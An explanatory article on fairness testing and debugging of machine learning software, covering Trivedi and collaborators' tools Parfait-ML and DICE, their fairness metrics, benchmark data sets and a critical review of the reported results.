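# Ashutosh Trivedi's work on fairness testing and debugging of machine learning software

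## Fairness defects and how software engineers test for them

Fairness testing is the branch of software testing that looks for programs that treat people differently because of a protected attribute, a feature such as sex, race or age on which a decision should not depend. Researchers call such behaviour a fairness defect or fairness bug. They look for it much as they look for crashes and slow code, by generating inputs, measuring what the program does with them, and trying to trace the bad behaviour to a cause. *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), found that 89% of the literature dated from 2019 or later.

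Ashutosh Trivedi teaches computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder, where he is an associate professor. According to his university profile, his research combines formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking what a system does) with reinforcement learning, game theory and software analysis. His closest collaborator on fairness is Saeid Tizpaz-Niari, who earned a doctorate at Boulder in 2020 and is now an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Chicago. The other main co-authors are Gang Tan of Pennsylvania State University and Verya Monjezi, who was at the University of Texas at El Paso at the time.

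Trivedi is a co-author, but not the first author, of the three papers central to this work. The University of Illinois Chicago's profile page *Saeid Tizpaz-Niari* lists Tizpaz-Niari first and Trivedi last on the papers about Parfait-ML, a tool that tests the settings of machine learning libraries, and TenForty, which tests tax-preparation software. It lists Monjezi first and Trivedi second on the paper about DICE, which measures and locates discrimination inside neural networks.

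### Discrimination without a coding mistake

Programmers write the decision rules of ordinary software themselves, but in machine learning they supply past cases with their outcomes, pick a learning algorithm and choose its hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. The algorithm then fits a rule that reproduces the past outcomes as well as it can. If a bank's loan officers used to turn down women more often than equally creditworthy men, a rule that counts being a woman against an applicant will reproduce their decisions better than one that ignores sex, so the algorithm will tend to choose the discriminatory rule. A reviewer will not find this defect by reading the code, because the code itself contains no error.

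Deleting the protected attribute before training, an approach called fairness through unawareness, fails because other columns carry the same information. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) point out in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* that a model can recover ethnicity from location when an ethnic group lives mostly in certain parts of a city. In American data, a ZIP code can stand in for race. In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) describe a 2016 case involving software Amazon used to decide which areas would get free same-day delivery. Race was not an explicit input, but the software left out minority neighbourhoods, often when every neighbourhood around them qualified.

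### Group fairness and individual fairness

Group fairness compares statistics between groups of people. Call the favourable decision (a loan, a low-risk score) the positive one. For each group g there are two rates:

TPR(g) = people in g who merit the favourable decision and get it ÷ all people in g who merit it

FPR(g) = people in g who do not merit it but get it anyway ÷ all people in g who do not merit it

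TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. "Merit" means only that the outcome on record is favourable: the borrower did repay, the defendant did not reoffend. The equal opportunity difference (EOD) and the average odds difference (AOD) between groups A and B are then

EOD = |TPR(A) − TPR(B)|

AOD = ( |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| + |FPR(A) − FPR(B)| ) ÷ 2

Take a bank with 150 applicants (the counts are invented):

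| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 20 |
| Approvals among them | 48 | 12 |
| Applicants who would default | 40 | 30 |
| Approvals among them | 8 | 3 |
| True positive rate | 48/60 = 0.80 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 8/40 = 0.20 | 3/30 = 0.10 |

The EOD is 0.20 and the AOD is (0.20 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.15. Ideally, both are zero. Tan (2023) explains in the talk *Debugging Machine Learning for Fairness* that when the EOD is zero in hiring, qualified men and qualified women have about the same chance of getting the job. With more than two groups, the EOD is the largest gap between any pair.

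Unlike the formulas above, those in the Parfait-ML paper, *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* (Tizpaz-Niari, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), have the whole group in the denominator for both rates. With the counts above, that would give 48/100 and 12/50, and an EOD of 0.24. The EOD would then depend on the share of good payers in each group, even if the model treated all good payers alike. This is probably a notation error, since the paper's text refers to ordinary true and false positive rates.

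Group measures can miss discrimination whichever denominator they use. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a lender that approves a random 30% of its purple applicants and the 30% of its green applicants who have the most savings. The approval rates match, but the two groups face quite different rules. Unfairness to one purple applicant can also cancel out unfairness to a green one. The example uses raw approval rates, but cancellation can also keep discrimination from showing up in the EOD and AOD, because they compare group averages.

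Individual fairness requires instead that similar people get similar decisions. Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues (2022), in *Software Fairness*, write this as |f(a) − f(a′)| ≤ τ, where a and a′ are similar people, f is the program and τ is the largest acceptable difference. "Similar" is hard to define, and fairness testers mostly use the narrowest definition. They make a counterfactual, a copy of a person's record in which only the protected attributes change, and call it individual discrimination when the person and the copy receive different decisions. For example, if a model predicts a high income for a 38-year-old man with a bachelor's degree who works 45 hours a week in sales, and a low income for a woman whose record is otherwise the same, that pair is one instance of individual discrimination.

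This definition is easy to check by machine, but it can miss indirect discrimination. A model that never receives race as an input will pass every such test on race, even if it uses ZIP codes as a proxy for race. Group measures can catch that case, so neither notion replaces the other. The copies can also describe people who could not exist. For example, changing "male" to "female" in a census record may leave "husband" in the relationship column. Some later work fixes this. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which Tan and Tizpaz-Niari's groups wrote without Trivedi, also changes "husband" to "wife".

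### Searching for bad cases

A tester normally needs an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct. This is simple for a sorting routine, but nobody can say what score a model should give an invented loan applicant. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Counterfactual tests avoid it by changing the applicant's race and checking whether the output stays the same, which does not require knowing whether the applicant deserves the loan. TenForty relies on similar comparisons between taxpayers. Testers must still choose a definition of fairness, and Chen and colleagues note that definitions can conflict and that some are mathematically impossible to satisfy together.

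The tester must then find the pairs. If 1% of all possible inputs are discriminatory, 300 random draws will include at least one with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Random draws do much worse when the discriminatory inputs are confined to a small part of the input space, or when a developer wants thousands of them for retraining. Search-based testing therefore uses an optimiser, which repeatedly runs the program on an input, scores how close the behaviour is to what the tester is looking for, and alters the input slightly, favouring changes that raise the score.

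The main testers before DICE differ in how they steer:

- Themis, by Galhotra and colleagues, samples at random and estimates the share of inputs on which a change of protected attribute changes the decision. They ran it on 20 systems, 12 of them from work that had set out to avoid discrimination, and found that some of the supposed cures failed badly.
- Aequitas, by Udeshi and colleagues, also starts at random, but then takes small steps around each discriminatory input it finds, because the neighbours of such an input tend to be discriminatory too. Up to 70% of the inputs it generated were.
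- ADF is for neural networks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, use the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change of input moves the output fastest, to push a person and a counterfactual towards different decisions.
- NeuronFair works from inside the network. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *NeuronFair*, find the neurons whose activity changes most when the protected attribute changes, and steer the search by those.

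In *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, Monjezi and colleagues (2023) note that these tools generate tens of thousands of discriminatory instances in a short time, but object that they give developers no further help. Each instance shows only whether the model discriminated, not how severely, so a developer with ten thousand of them cannot tell which are the worst. The developer also cannot tell whether the fault lies in the data or in the training.

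The complaint is fair for Themis and Aequitas but a little too broad for NeuronFair. Zheng and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron reacted to the protected attribute, used those measurements to pick out the most biased layer, and found that discrimination fell when they set the suspect neurons to zero. But their measure is averaged over many pairs of records, so it describes the network and does not rank one person's case against another's. Developers might also not need a diagnosis to reduce discrimination. Zhang and colleagues retrained their models on the samples that ADF had found and cut discrimination by 57.2% on average on tabular data, though this left a good part of the problem in place and did not explain where it came from.

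### Explanations from decision trees

Trivedi and Tizpaz-Niari had already built a method for explaining performance defects. In *Differential Performance Debugging with Discriminant Regression Trees*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018, Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and colleagues (2017) studied programs that run much longer on some inputs than on others of the same size. One case was Apache FOP, a Java program that renders documents as PDF and other formats. A user had complained that it took seven times as long to render one PNG image as another of the same size.

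Their tool, DPDebugger, takes many runs of the program, plots running time against image size, and sorts the points into clusters that each follow a straight line. It then learns a decision tree to tell the clusters apart. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in labels, here "fast" or "slow". The learning algorithm tries many questions of the form "is this feature at most t?", keeps the one that splits the runs into the two least mixed groups, and repeats the process within each group. One common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σp², where p is the share of each label in the group. A group of five fast runs and five slow ones has an impurity of 0.5, and a question that separates them perfectly produces two groups with an impurity of zero. The analyst reads the path to each leaf as an if-then rule. Such trees are usually built to predict unknown labels,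 but here the clustering has already supplied the labels.

The Apache FOP tree uses function calls inside the program, since properties of the images would not have been enough. JPEG files all fell in the fast cluster, but PNG files fell in both. The tree split the PNG files by how often the program had called a function that reads the colour profile. More than one call meant that the image had a compressed colour scheme, which the program had to unpack. Oversized images also caused slow runs. An analyst could therefore conclude that the slowness was inherent in the images, not a programming error, without going through the program's nearly 40,000 methods.

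The 2020 follow-up, *Detecting and Understanding Real-World Differential Performance Bugs in Machine Learning Libraries*, did uncover errors. Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and Trivedi added a fuzzer, which produces test inputs by repeated mutation, and learned separate decision trees over the program's settings and its internal events. They ran the tool, DPFuzz, for about two hours on logistic regression in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, and found four clusters of behaviour. The tree over settings showed that with one of the solvers, a tolerance of exactly zero made the program slow, while a tolerance of 0.000001 did not. The tree over internal events, built from 1,673 candidate features, led to the line responsible. The loop stopped only when the gradient fell below the tolerance, so when both were zero the program kept computing needlessly. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal"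 fixes the bug. Developers have since fixed four bugs from the paper, including this one.

Parfait-ML applies the same method to fairness, with bias in place of running time and hyperparameters as the features. A decision tree shows which features correlate with a cluster but not which ones cause it, and more than one tree may fit (the published tree of internal events was one of five accurate candidates). In the scikit-learn case, the researchers could check the tree's explanation by finding the faulty comparison in the source file. Bias may not come from a faulty line of code, which makes the explanation harder to confirm.

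### The data sets

Four public data sets come up again and again in this work. The sizes are those that the Parfait-ML paper gives.

| Data set | Records | What the model predicts | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census | 48,842 | Whether a person earns over $50,000 a year | Sex, race |
| German Credit | 1,000 (about 700 good credits) | Whether a borrower is a good credit risk | Sex |
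| COMPAS | 7,214 | Whether a defendant will reoffend | Sex, race |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | Whether a customer will subscribe to a bank's offer | Age |

According to *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods for training fairer models, the Adult records come from the 1994 US census, and the COMPAS task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. COMPAS is named after a risk-scoring program that some American courts use. Galhotra and colleagues cite the finding that this program wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Because the favourable label is "low risk", this is a gap in true positive rates, which the EOD measures.

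The main published criticism of these datasets is that researchers use them largely because other researchers did. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, finds that Adult, COMPAS and German Credit are the most used in the field and attributes their popularity to a few early, influential papers. It finds some merit in them because they come from real human processes, record protected attributes, and contain groups with different rates of favourable outcomes. But it advises scepticism towards broad real-world claims based on them, and it calls experiments that extract a sex variable from German Credit "noisy at best". German Credit is also small. If a researcher holds back a quarter of its 1,000 records for validation, and one group has 50 good credits among those 250, changing the decision on one of the 50 moves that group's true positive rate by two percentage points.

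Researchers still use these datasets despite the criticism. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025), for example, tests its method on all three. They work well enough for comparing tools on equal terms, but a small EOD on Adult is not evidence of how a lender's model treats its applicants today.

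## How library settings change a model's bias

Parfait-ML keeps the data fixed, varies the hyperparameters and trains a new model each time, whereas most fairness testing tools give a finished model inputs describing different people. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues built it for people training models, who can use it to pick a configuration with little bias, and for library maintainers, who can use it to find the options that tend to produce biased models, then remove them or warn about them.

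### The search

The user supplies a learning algorithm, the permitted values of each hyperparameter, a data set split into training and validation records, and a protected attribute. The basic search then runs as follows:

1. Train a model with the library's default configuration, measure its accuracy, AOD and EOD on the validation records, and store the result.
2. Pick a stored configuration, favouring recent ones. With n in store, the i-th has probability 2i/(n(n+1)), so out of ten the newest has an 18% chance and the oldest 2%.
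3. Change one hyperparameter, for example by raising the maximum tree depth by one.
4. Retrain and measure again.
5. Keep the new configuration if no stored one dominates it, and go back to step 2 until time runs out.

One configuration fairness-dominates another if its model is more accurate and less biased, and bias-dominates it if its model is more accurate and more biased. The twined Pareto set contains every configuration that no other fairness-dominates and every configuration that no other bias-dominates, so it traces both the fairest and the most biased models available at each level of accuracy.

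Suppose the search has found model A with 81% accuracy and an EOD of 5%, B with 80% and 1%, C with 80% and 20%, and D with 79% and 10%. A belongs to the set because no other model is more accurate. B belongs on the fair side because only A is more accurate, and A is more biased. C belongs on the biased side because only A is more accurate, and A is less biased. D is excluded because B is both more accurate and less biased, while C is both more accurate and more biased.

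Accuracy also acts as a constraint: a configuration is valid only if its accuracy is at most one percentage point below the default's.

The published code is cruder than this. *main_coverage.py*, one of the three search programs in the tool's repository, reuses a configuration as a starting point only if it set a new record for AOD or ran a new path through the library's code. The program doesn't steer its search towards fair models, but it logs every valid configuration it tries, including fair ones. It also appears to mutate the stored configuration instead of a copy, so an unhelpful change stays in place for the next attempt.

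### Does guiding the search help?

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues compared three strategies. Random search draws each configuration independently. Black-box search mutates stored configurations, as in the steps above. Gray-box search does the same but also records which lines of the library run, and keeps configurations that have acceptable accuracy and follow a new path through the code.

They tried all three on five scikit-learn algorithms (logistic regression, random forests, support vector machines, decision trees and discriminant analysis) and six tasks. Each task paired a data set with one of its protected attributes, such as Census with sex. They ran each combination ten times for four hours each time, for a total of 900 runs and 3,600 hours.

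Mutation-based search found a significantly wider range of bias than random search in five cases, all involving decision trees. On Census with sex, random search produced only 158 valid configurations per run and a 41-point gap between the highest and lowest EOD, while black-box search produced 7,351 configurations and a 53-point gap. Most random settings for a single tree probably ruin its accuracy, which would favour a search that starts from a working default. For the other four algorithms, random search did about as well.

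Code coverage gave no significant gain. The authors attribute this to bias not coming from mistakes in the code, so that reaching new lines does not lead to new bias. They add that their implementation may be at fault, and two features of the program could be responsible. Python's tracing facility records only lines written in Python, while scikit-learn does much of its training in compiled code. The program also combines the executed lines with exclusive-or, which cancels identical entries in pairs, so a line that runs an even number of times disappears and one extra pass through a loop can look like a new path. A better coverage signal might still help.

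### How far the bias moves

Logistic regression models on Census, with sex as the protected attribute, had EODs from 0.1% to 23.0% even when their accuracy was within one percentage point of the best. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer the less biased ones. For random forests on the same task, the range was 7.5% to 23.0%. Some ranges were far narrower. The most accurate decision trees on German Credit had EODs from 10.8% to 12.1%, and discriminant analysis on COMPAS with race never exceeded 0.5%.

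### Tracing bias to particular settings

The debugging part of Parfait-ML adapts DPDebugger's method. It groups the valid configurations into two or three clusters by accuracy and AOD, using spectral clustering, which links nearby points into a network and cuts it where the links are weakest. The decision tree over the hyperparameters is limited to three levels of splits so that a developer can read it.

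For random forests on Census with sex as the protected attribute, two of the three clusters had similar accuracy but very different AOD. They differed in max_features, the number of columns the algorithm may consider when it splits a group. Configurations that allowed all 14 columns fell in the fairer cluster, while those that allowed only the square root or base-2 logarithm of that number, which both round down to three, fell in the more biased one.

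Six tasks, three search strategies and ten repetitions give 180 trees per algorithm. The settings that recurred most were these:

| Algorithm | Setting (trees containing it, out of 180) | Consistent effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | max_features (170), min_weight_fraction_leaf (160) | Yes |
| Decision tree | min_fraction_leaf (114), max_features (114) | Yes |
| Logistic regression | solver (175), tol (53), fit_intercept (50) | Partly, in combination |
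| Discriminant analysis | tol (141) | No, the threshold changes with the task |
| Support vector machine | degree (53) | No |

Each task has 30 trees, so max_features must appear in at least 20 of the 30 for every task. This is good evidence that the setting matters for random forests. However, the trees for each task all come from the same records, so the evidence covers only six tasks on four data sets.

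Trivedi and his co-authors explain the effect of the leaf settings, which fix the smallest share of the training data that a leaf, or final group, in a decision tree may hold. Disadvantaged groups tend to have fewer records, and a leaf predicts the most common outcome among its records. In an invented example, 30 of 40 women in similar jobs are high earners. With no minimum leaf size, a tree can give these women their own leaf and label it "high income". If every leaf must hold at least 100 people, the tree may merge them with 60 others, of whom 10 are high earners. Only 40 of the 100 people in the leaf are then high earners, so the model labels them all "low income" and is wrong about the 30 high-earning women.

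For max_features, Trivedi and his coauthors cite Jie Zhang and Mark Harman, who reported in 2021 that models trained on fewer features were more biased. A plausible mechanism is that a random draw of three columns often omits the ones that best identify qualified members of the smaller group, so the tree has to split on what remains, including stand-ins for sex such as marital status.

The logistic regression result is harder to interpret. The solver is the routine that fits the model's weights, and every solver should approach the same best set of weights for a given penalty. If the solver changes the bias, some runs have probably stopped too early. *main_coverage.py* leaves the columns unscaled by default, which slows some solvers down, so part of the range from 0.1% to 23.0% may come from comparing fully fitted models with ones that stopped early. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues also give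 advice that is inconsistent with their results. They say that the solver newton-cg often gives low bias when the model includes an intercept (a constant term), but their published tree for Census with sex puts that combination in the more biased cluster.

### Using the search to reduce bias

To test Parfait-ML as a remedy, the authors ran it for six minutes, took the configuration with the least bias, and compared it with exponentiated gradient. That method trains a family of models under a fairness constraint and draws one of them at random, by weight, for each prediction. Four algorithms and six tasks gave 24 cases. The results for random forests on German Credit were among the best:

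| Method | Accuracy | EOD |
|---|---|---|
| Default configuration | 74.0% | 11.6% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 70.4% | 8.3% |
| Parfait-ML | 78.1% | 0.1% |
| Both together | 70.8% | 0.5% |

The paper reports that Parfait-ML reduced the EOD in 23 of the 24 cases and lowered accuracy in one, but its table does not support the count of 23. The default support vector machine already had an EOD of zero on both COMPAS tasks, which leaves 22 possible reductions, and one of those (random forests on Census with sex, from 5.4% to 5.0%) is within the margin of error. Among the remaining 21, the default and exponentiated gradient figures for the support vector machine on Bank Marketing are identical to the random forest's, which looks like a copying error. Exponentiated gradient reduced the EOD in 18 cases, by the paper's count, and lowered accuracy in 11.

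The other comparison was with Fairway, by Chakraborty and colleagues, which tunes a few hand-picked hyperparameters with an optimiser called FLASH. Given equal time, between 2.5 seconds and about two minutes, Parfait-ML did better in 6 of 12 cases and worse in 2. Fairway did clearly better for logistic regression on Census with sex as the protected attribute, with an EOD of 0.2% against 4.3%. Fairway's results depended on the hand-picking, however. Adding three more hyperparameters lowered its accuracy on COMPAS with sex from 97.1% to 89.7% and raised its EOD from zero to 3.1%. The table for this comparison also contains an inconsistency, giving Parfait-ML an AOD of 0.0% and an EOD of 5.6% for decision trees on Bank Marketing. One model cannot have both, because the AOD is always at least half the EOD.

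### How far to trust the figures

The most serious problem is that Parfait-ML chooses configurations and scores them on the same validation records, of which German Credit has 250. At the pace of the four-hour runs, the search would try about a thousand random forest configurations in six minutes, and with so many attempts, one may show almost no gap between men and women by luck. If the 250 records included 120 creditworthy men and 56 creditworthy women, and a model approved 90% of each group in the long run, chance would typically move the measured gap by about five percentage points. An EOD of 0.1% is therefore weak evidence that the true gap is near zero. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) makes the general point that bias measured after tuning can systematically misstate the bias on future data, and its experiments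 use additional data sets for tuning.

The published margins of error do not cover this risk. *main_coverage.py* splits the data the same way every time, so its repetitions differ only in the path of the search. A margin of 0.0% means the search kept finding equally good configurations for those records.

Some of the fairest models may be useless. On German Credit, the support vector machine, the decision tree and Fairway's logistic regression all reached an EOD of zero at exactly 70.4% accuracy. About 70% of the borrowers are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would be about 70% accurate. It would also have an EOD of zero, because every good borrower of either sex would get the loan. The paper does not report that this happened, but the identical results are hard to explain otherwise.

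Default settings can also be a weak baseline. On the Census dataset with sex as the protected attribute, the default support vector machine had an accuracy of 66.5%, while always guessing "low income" gives about 76%.

On COMPAS, every algorithm reached 97.1% accuracy, while the best fair models in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, by Perrone, Donini and colleagues, reached about 70% on the same prediction problem. One of the 28 columns in the Parfait-ML version of the dataset probably reveals the outcome being predicted. A nearly perfect model makes few mistakes about either group, so its EOD is close to zero, which would make the eight COMPAS cases in the exponentiated gradient comparison uninformative.

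The apparent misprint in the paper's rate formulas did not affect the measurements in *main_coverage.py*, which computes true and false positive rates with standard functions from the fairness library Fairlearn. The same file compares only white and black people in the Census dataset, although the paper describes the groups as white and non-white.

The results on the larger data sets are more reliable. For logistic regression on Census, with sex as the protected attribute, Parfait-ML cut the EOD from 9.7% to 0.1% while accuracy fell from 80.5% to 80.2%. These figures come from about 12,200 validation records, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop in EOD. But exponentiated gradient cut the EOD to 0.8% with no loss of accuracy, so Parfait-ML's advantage in this case was small.

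Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues list several limits of their work. They regard the data as the main source of discrimination and say that configurations alone cannot remove it. Their search may not find the important settings in the time allowed. EOD, AOD and overall accuracy do not account for how the groups are distributed, and they leave open whether the algorithms and tasks they tested are representative.

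### Predicting bias without training

Parfait-ML has to train a model for every configuration it tries. In *Predicting Fairness of ML Software Configurations* (2024), Robles Herrera, Monjezi, Trivedi and colleagues asked whether a regression model could predict the AOD from the hyperparameters alone. They trained four kinds of predictor on 80% of the configurations logged in four-hour Parfait-ML runs and tested them on the rest. Their main score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

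An ensemble of regression trees did best, with an R² of at least 0.95 in 12 of 30 combinations of algorithm and task, and above 0.8 in 22. These scores may be too high. The search produces many configurations by changing one setting of an earlier one, so a random split will often put nearly identical configurations in both the training and test sets.

Accurate predictions on the same data set also save little, because the developer has already trained hundreds or thousands of models to get them. The method would pay off if a predictor built on one year's data worked on the next year's. The researchers tested this with census income data from 2014, 2015 and 2018:

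| Gap between data sets | R² above 0.95 | No better than guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Three or four years | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The predictor succeeded only for logistic regression and discriminant analysis with sex as the protected attribute. For logistic regression, R² was 0.979 from 2014 to 2015 and 0.961 from 2014 to 2018. With race as the protected attribute, it fell to 0.617 after one year, and the predictor was useless for 2018. The predictor failed in every test on decision trees. A developer would have to train new models to find out whether the predictor worked in a given case, and Robles Herrera and colleagues left measuring the actual savings to future work.

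### Other evidence on hyperparameters

Perrone and colleagues, a team at Amazon, reached a similar conclusion by another method. Their tool, FairBO, fits one statistical model to the accuracies seen so far and another to the bias. It then tries the configuration with the highest value of

expected gain in accuracy × probability that the bias stays under the limit

Most of their experiments limit the difference in approval rates between groups. For random forests on COMPAS, that difference fell from 0.13 to 0.04, while accuracy fell from 69% to 67%. On Adult, FairBO found a good fair model five times faster than random search. A standard search method that optimised only for accuracy sometimes found no acceptable model.

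The best specialised method, FERM, which builds the fairness constraint into training, had lower error rates than FairBO. With the difference limited to 0.1, FERM's error rates were 16.4% on Adult, 18.5% on German Credit and 28.5% on COMPAS, compared with 17.5%, 19.6% and 30.7% for FairBO's linear models. FairBO did beat two other specialised methods, and it has the advantage of working with any algorithm and any measure of bias.

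The two groups disagree about regularisation, meaning settings that keep a model simple. Perrone and colleagues found that these settings, usually maximum depth in random forests, affected bias most, and they argue that simpler models are fairer because they rely less on the protected attribute. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) supports them with results on US income data, where unfairness was lower in decision trees one or two levels deep and rose with complexity before levelling off. But Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues found that a minimum leaf size, which also keeps a tree simple, increased bias. Both findings can be right, since moderate simplification may erase the distinctions that help a small group, while extreme simplification gives nearly everyone the same answer and so closes the gap. The two groups also measured bias differently. Perrone and colleagues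 did not vary max_features, so their results do not test the main random forest finding.

Evidence from other kinds of model is mixed. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that in image models the choice of optimiser affected fairness more clearly than other hyperparameters, though the effect depended heavily on the data set. Batch size had a small and inconsistent effect. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) studied models trained with a technique that protects the privacy of individual records. Tuning these models for performance always improved performance but did not reliably improve fairness, and on one employment data set it did not improve any measure of fairness. A developer who wants a fairer model therefore has to measure bias during tuning.

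The most direct challenge comes from Trivedi's collaborators. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the influential settings stay the same when the data change slightly. From each data set they inferred a causal graph, a diagram of which columns influence which. The data often don't determine the direction of influence, so occupation might depend on gender in one version of the graph and the reverse in another. They generated artificial data from different versions, ran Parfait-ML's search on logistic regression for four hours, and ranked the hyperparameters by their influence on the EOD.

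The rankings changed. The setting for whether the model has an intercept ranked in the top four for five of six data sets under one version of the graph, but for only one under the other. The solver made only 2 of the 12 top-four lists, although it had appeared in 175 of the 180 trees in 2022. Monjezi and colleagues found no evidence for universally fair or unfair hyperparameters, although their introduction describes logistic regression's settings as robust. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because the artificial data come from simple linear models and the ranking method is new. But the result fits the earlier signs that the solver's effect depends on circumstances. The hyperparameter experiments did not include random forests, so nobody in this line of work has yet tested the max_features result in the same way.

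## Measuring and locating discrimination inside neural networks

DICE examines a single trained neural network, whereas Parfait-ML compares many models. DICE estimates how much the network's scores depend on protected attributes, looks for the people whose scores depend on them most, and tries to find the neurons responsible. A neural network passes a record through several layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The last layer produces a probability for each possible decision.

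### Counting discrimination in bits

DICE takes one person's record and makes a copy for every combination of protected values, leaving the other columns unchanged. The Census dataset has two sexes, five races and nine age bands, which gives 90 copies. DICE runs all the copies through the network and sorts their scores into groups, so that no two scores in a group differ by more than a tolerance, which Monjezi and colleagues set at 0.025. If the protected attributes have no effect, all the scores fall into one group.

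Quantitative individual discrimination (QID) expresses the result in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For m equally likely combinations that fall into k groups of sizes n₁ to nₖ, there are two versions:

Shannon QID = log₂ m − Σ (nᵢ/m) × log₂ nᵢ

Min-entropy QID = log₂ m − log₂ (m/k) = log₂ k

In the Shannon version, log₂ m is the uncertainty about the person's protected values before anyone sees the score, and the sum is the average uncertainty left afterwards. The min-entropy version measures how much the score helps someone guess the combination of protected values in one try. The score raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/m to k/m on average.

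The paper's example has 16 combinations (two sexes, two races and four age bands):

| Sizes of the groups | Shannon QID | Min-entropy QID |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.875 | 2.32 |
| 16 groups of 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

For the uneven case, the remaining uncertainty is (8×3 + 4×2 + 2×1) ÷ 16 = 2.125 bits, so Shannon QID is 4 − 2.125 = 1.875 bits. The even split therefore shows more discrimination than the uneven one under Shannon QID, but less under min-entropy QID.

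Monjezi and colleagues rank cases by min-entropy because they regard the uneven pattern as more subtle and more serious. That choice is debatable, since min-entropy ignores the sizes of the groups. If 15 copies score alike and one does not, min-entropy is 1 bit, the same as for an even split into two groups of eight. Shannon QID is 0.34 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second. Min-entropy is useful for spotting a rare combination that the network scores oddly, but it is a crude measure of overall severity.

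Neither version uses the decision itself. For example, a bank might approve everyone who scores above 0.5. Copies that score 0.90 and 0.94 fall into different groups even though both get the loan. Copies that score 0.49 and 0.51 can share a group even though only one is approved. With a tolerance, a QID of zero therefore does not strictly rule out individual discrimination, although the paper says it does.

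### Searching for the most severe cases

The search works as follows:

1. Sort the data set into clusters of similar records and pick a starting record from one of them.
2. Run the record's m copies through the network and group the scores.
3. Pick two copies from the largest group, compute the gradient for each, and find the non-protected columns in which both gradients point the same way.
4. Move the record one step in that direction and return to step 2, up to ten times.
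5. Whenever the number of groups rises, or stays the same while the scores spread further apart, search the neighbourhood of the record.

Steps 2 to 4 are the global phase, which tries to split the largest group into smaller ones. Step 5 is the local phase, in which L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, makes small changes to the record for up to 1,000 iterations, trying to increase the number of groups between the lowest and highest scores. DICE saves every record it tries.

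Monjezi and colleagues tested DICE on ten six-layer networks. Besides the four data sets described earlier, they used data on credit card default, heart disease, diabetes, student performance and two years of a US medical expenditure survey. In one-hour runs, the search increased the number of groups 3.4-fold on average.

The Census network used the most protected information, 4.05 of a possible 5.3 bits. The maximum is log₂ 40 because a tolerance of 0.025 allows about 40 groups between 0 and 1. The German Credit network used the smallest share, 1.61 of 4.0 bits. The paper presents 4.05 bits as the worst case the search found on Census, but it appears to be an average, since the paper also reports about six cases per run at 5.3 bits.

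Those six were among 230,593 generated cases, so a developer could inspect the worst ones by hand. The ranking was much less useful on Bank Marketing, where more than 5,000 cases tied for first. Age, divided into nine bands, was the only protected attribute there, and the search regularly reached the maximum of nine groups.

To compare DICE with earlier tools, the authors counted ordinary discriminatory cases, in which the decision changes. These are the results for 15-minute runs on Census with sex as the protected attribute:

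| Tool | Cases found | Success rate of local search | Time to first case | Time to 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 10,400 | 10.3% | 0.02 s | 88.5 s |
| ADF | 18,200 | 18.3% | 0.5 s | 52.1 s |
| NeuronFair | 21,600 | 19.5% | 0.05 s | 38.8 s |
| DICE | 79,000 | 74.0% | 0.5 s | 9.8 s |

DICE found the most cases on every data set, but it averaged 1.46 seconds across all tests to find its first case, compared with 0.03 seconds for Aequitas. Monjezi and colleagues suspect that DICE does better because the number of groups gives the search a smoother signal than a yes-or-no result, but they did not test this by running DICE with a yes-or-no signal. The counts are also a poor measure of variety, because all four tools search near cases they have already found, and thousands of neighbouring records may reflect a single fault.

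### Tracing discrimination to a neuron

DICE's debugging part first looks for the layer where the protected attributes start to matter most. For each layer i, it computes δᵢ, the largest difference in the layer's outputs between two copies of the same person. It then picks the layer with the biggest relative jump over the layers before it:

ρᵢ = (δᵢ − largest earlier δ) ÷ (largest earlier δ + 0.0000001)

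DICE picked layer 2 in seven networks and layers 3, 4 and 5 in one each. Within that layer, it forces one neuron at a time to stay on or off and compares the average number of groups in the two conditions. It considers only settings that keep accuracy within five percentage points of the original. Because DICE changes the neuron itself, the comparison gives better evidence of cause than the correlations in Parfait-ML's decision trees. The proposed repair is to leave the most influential neuron permanently on or off.

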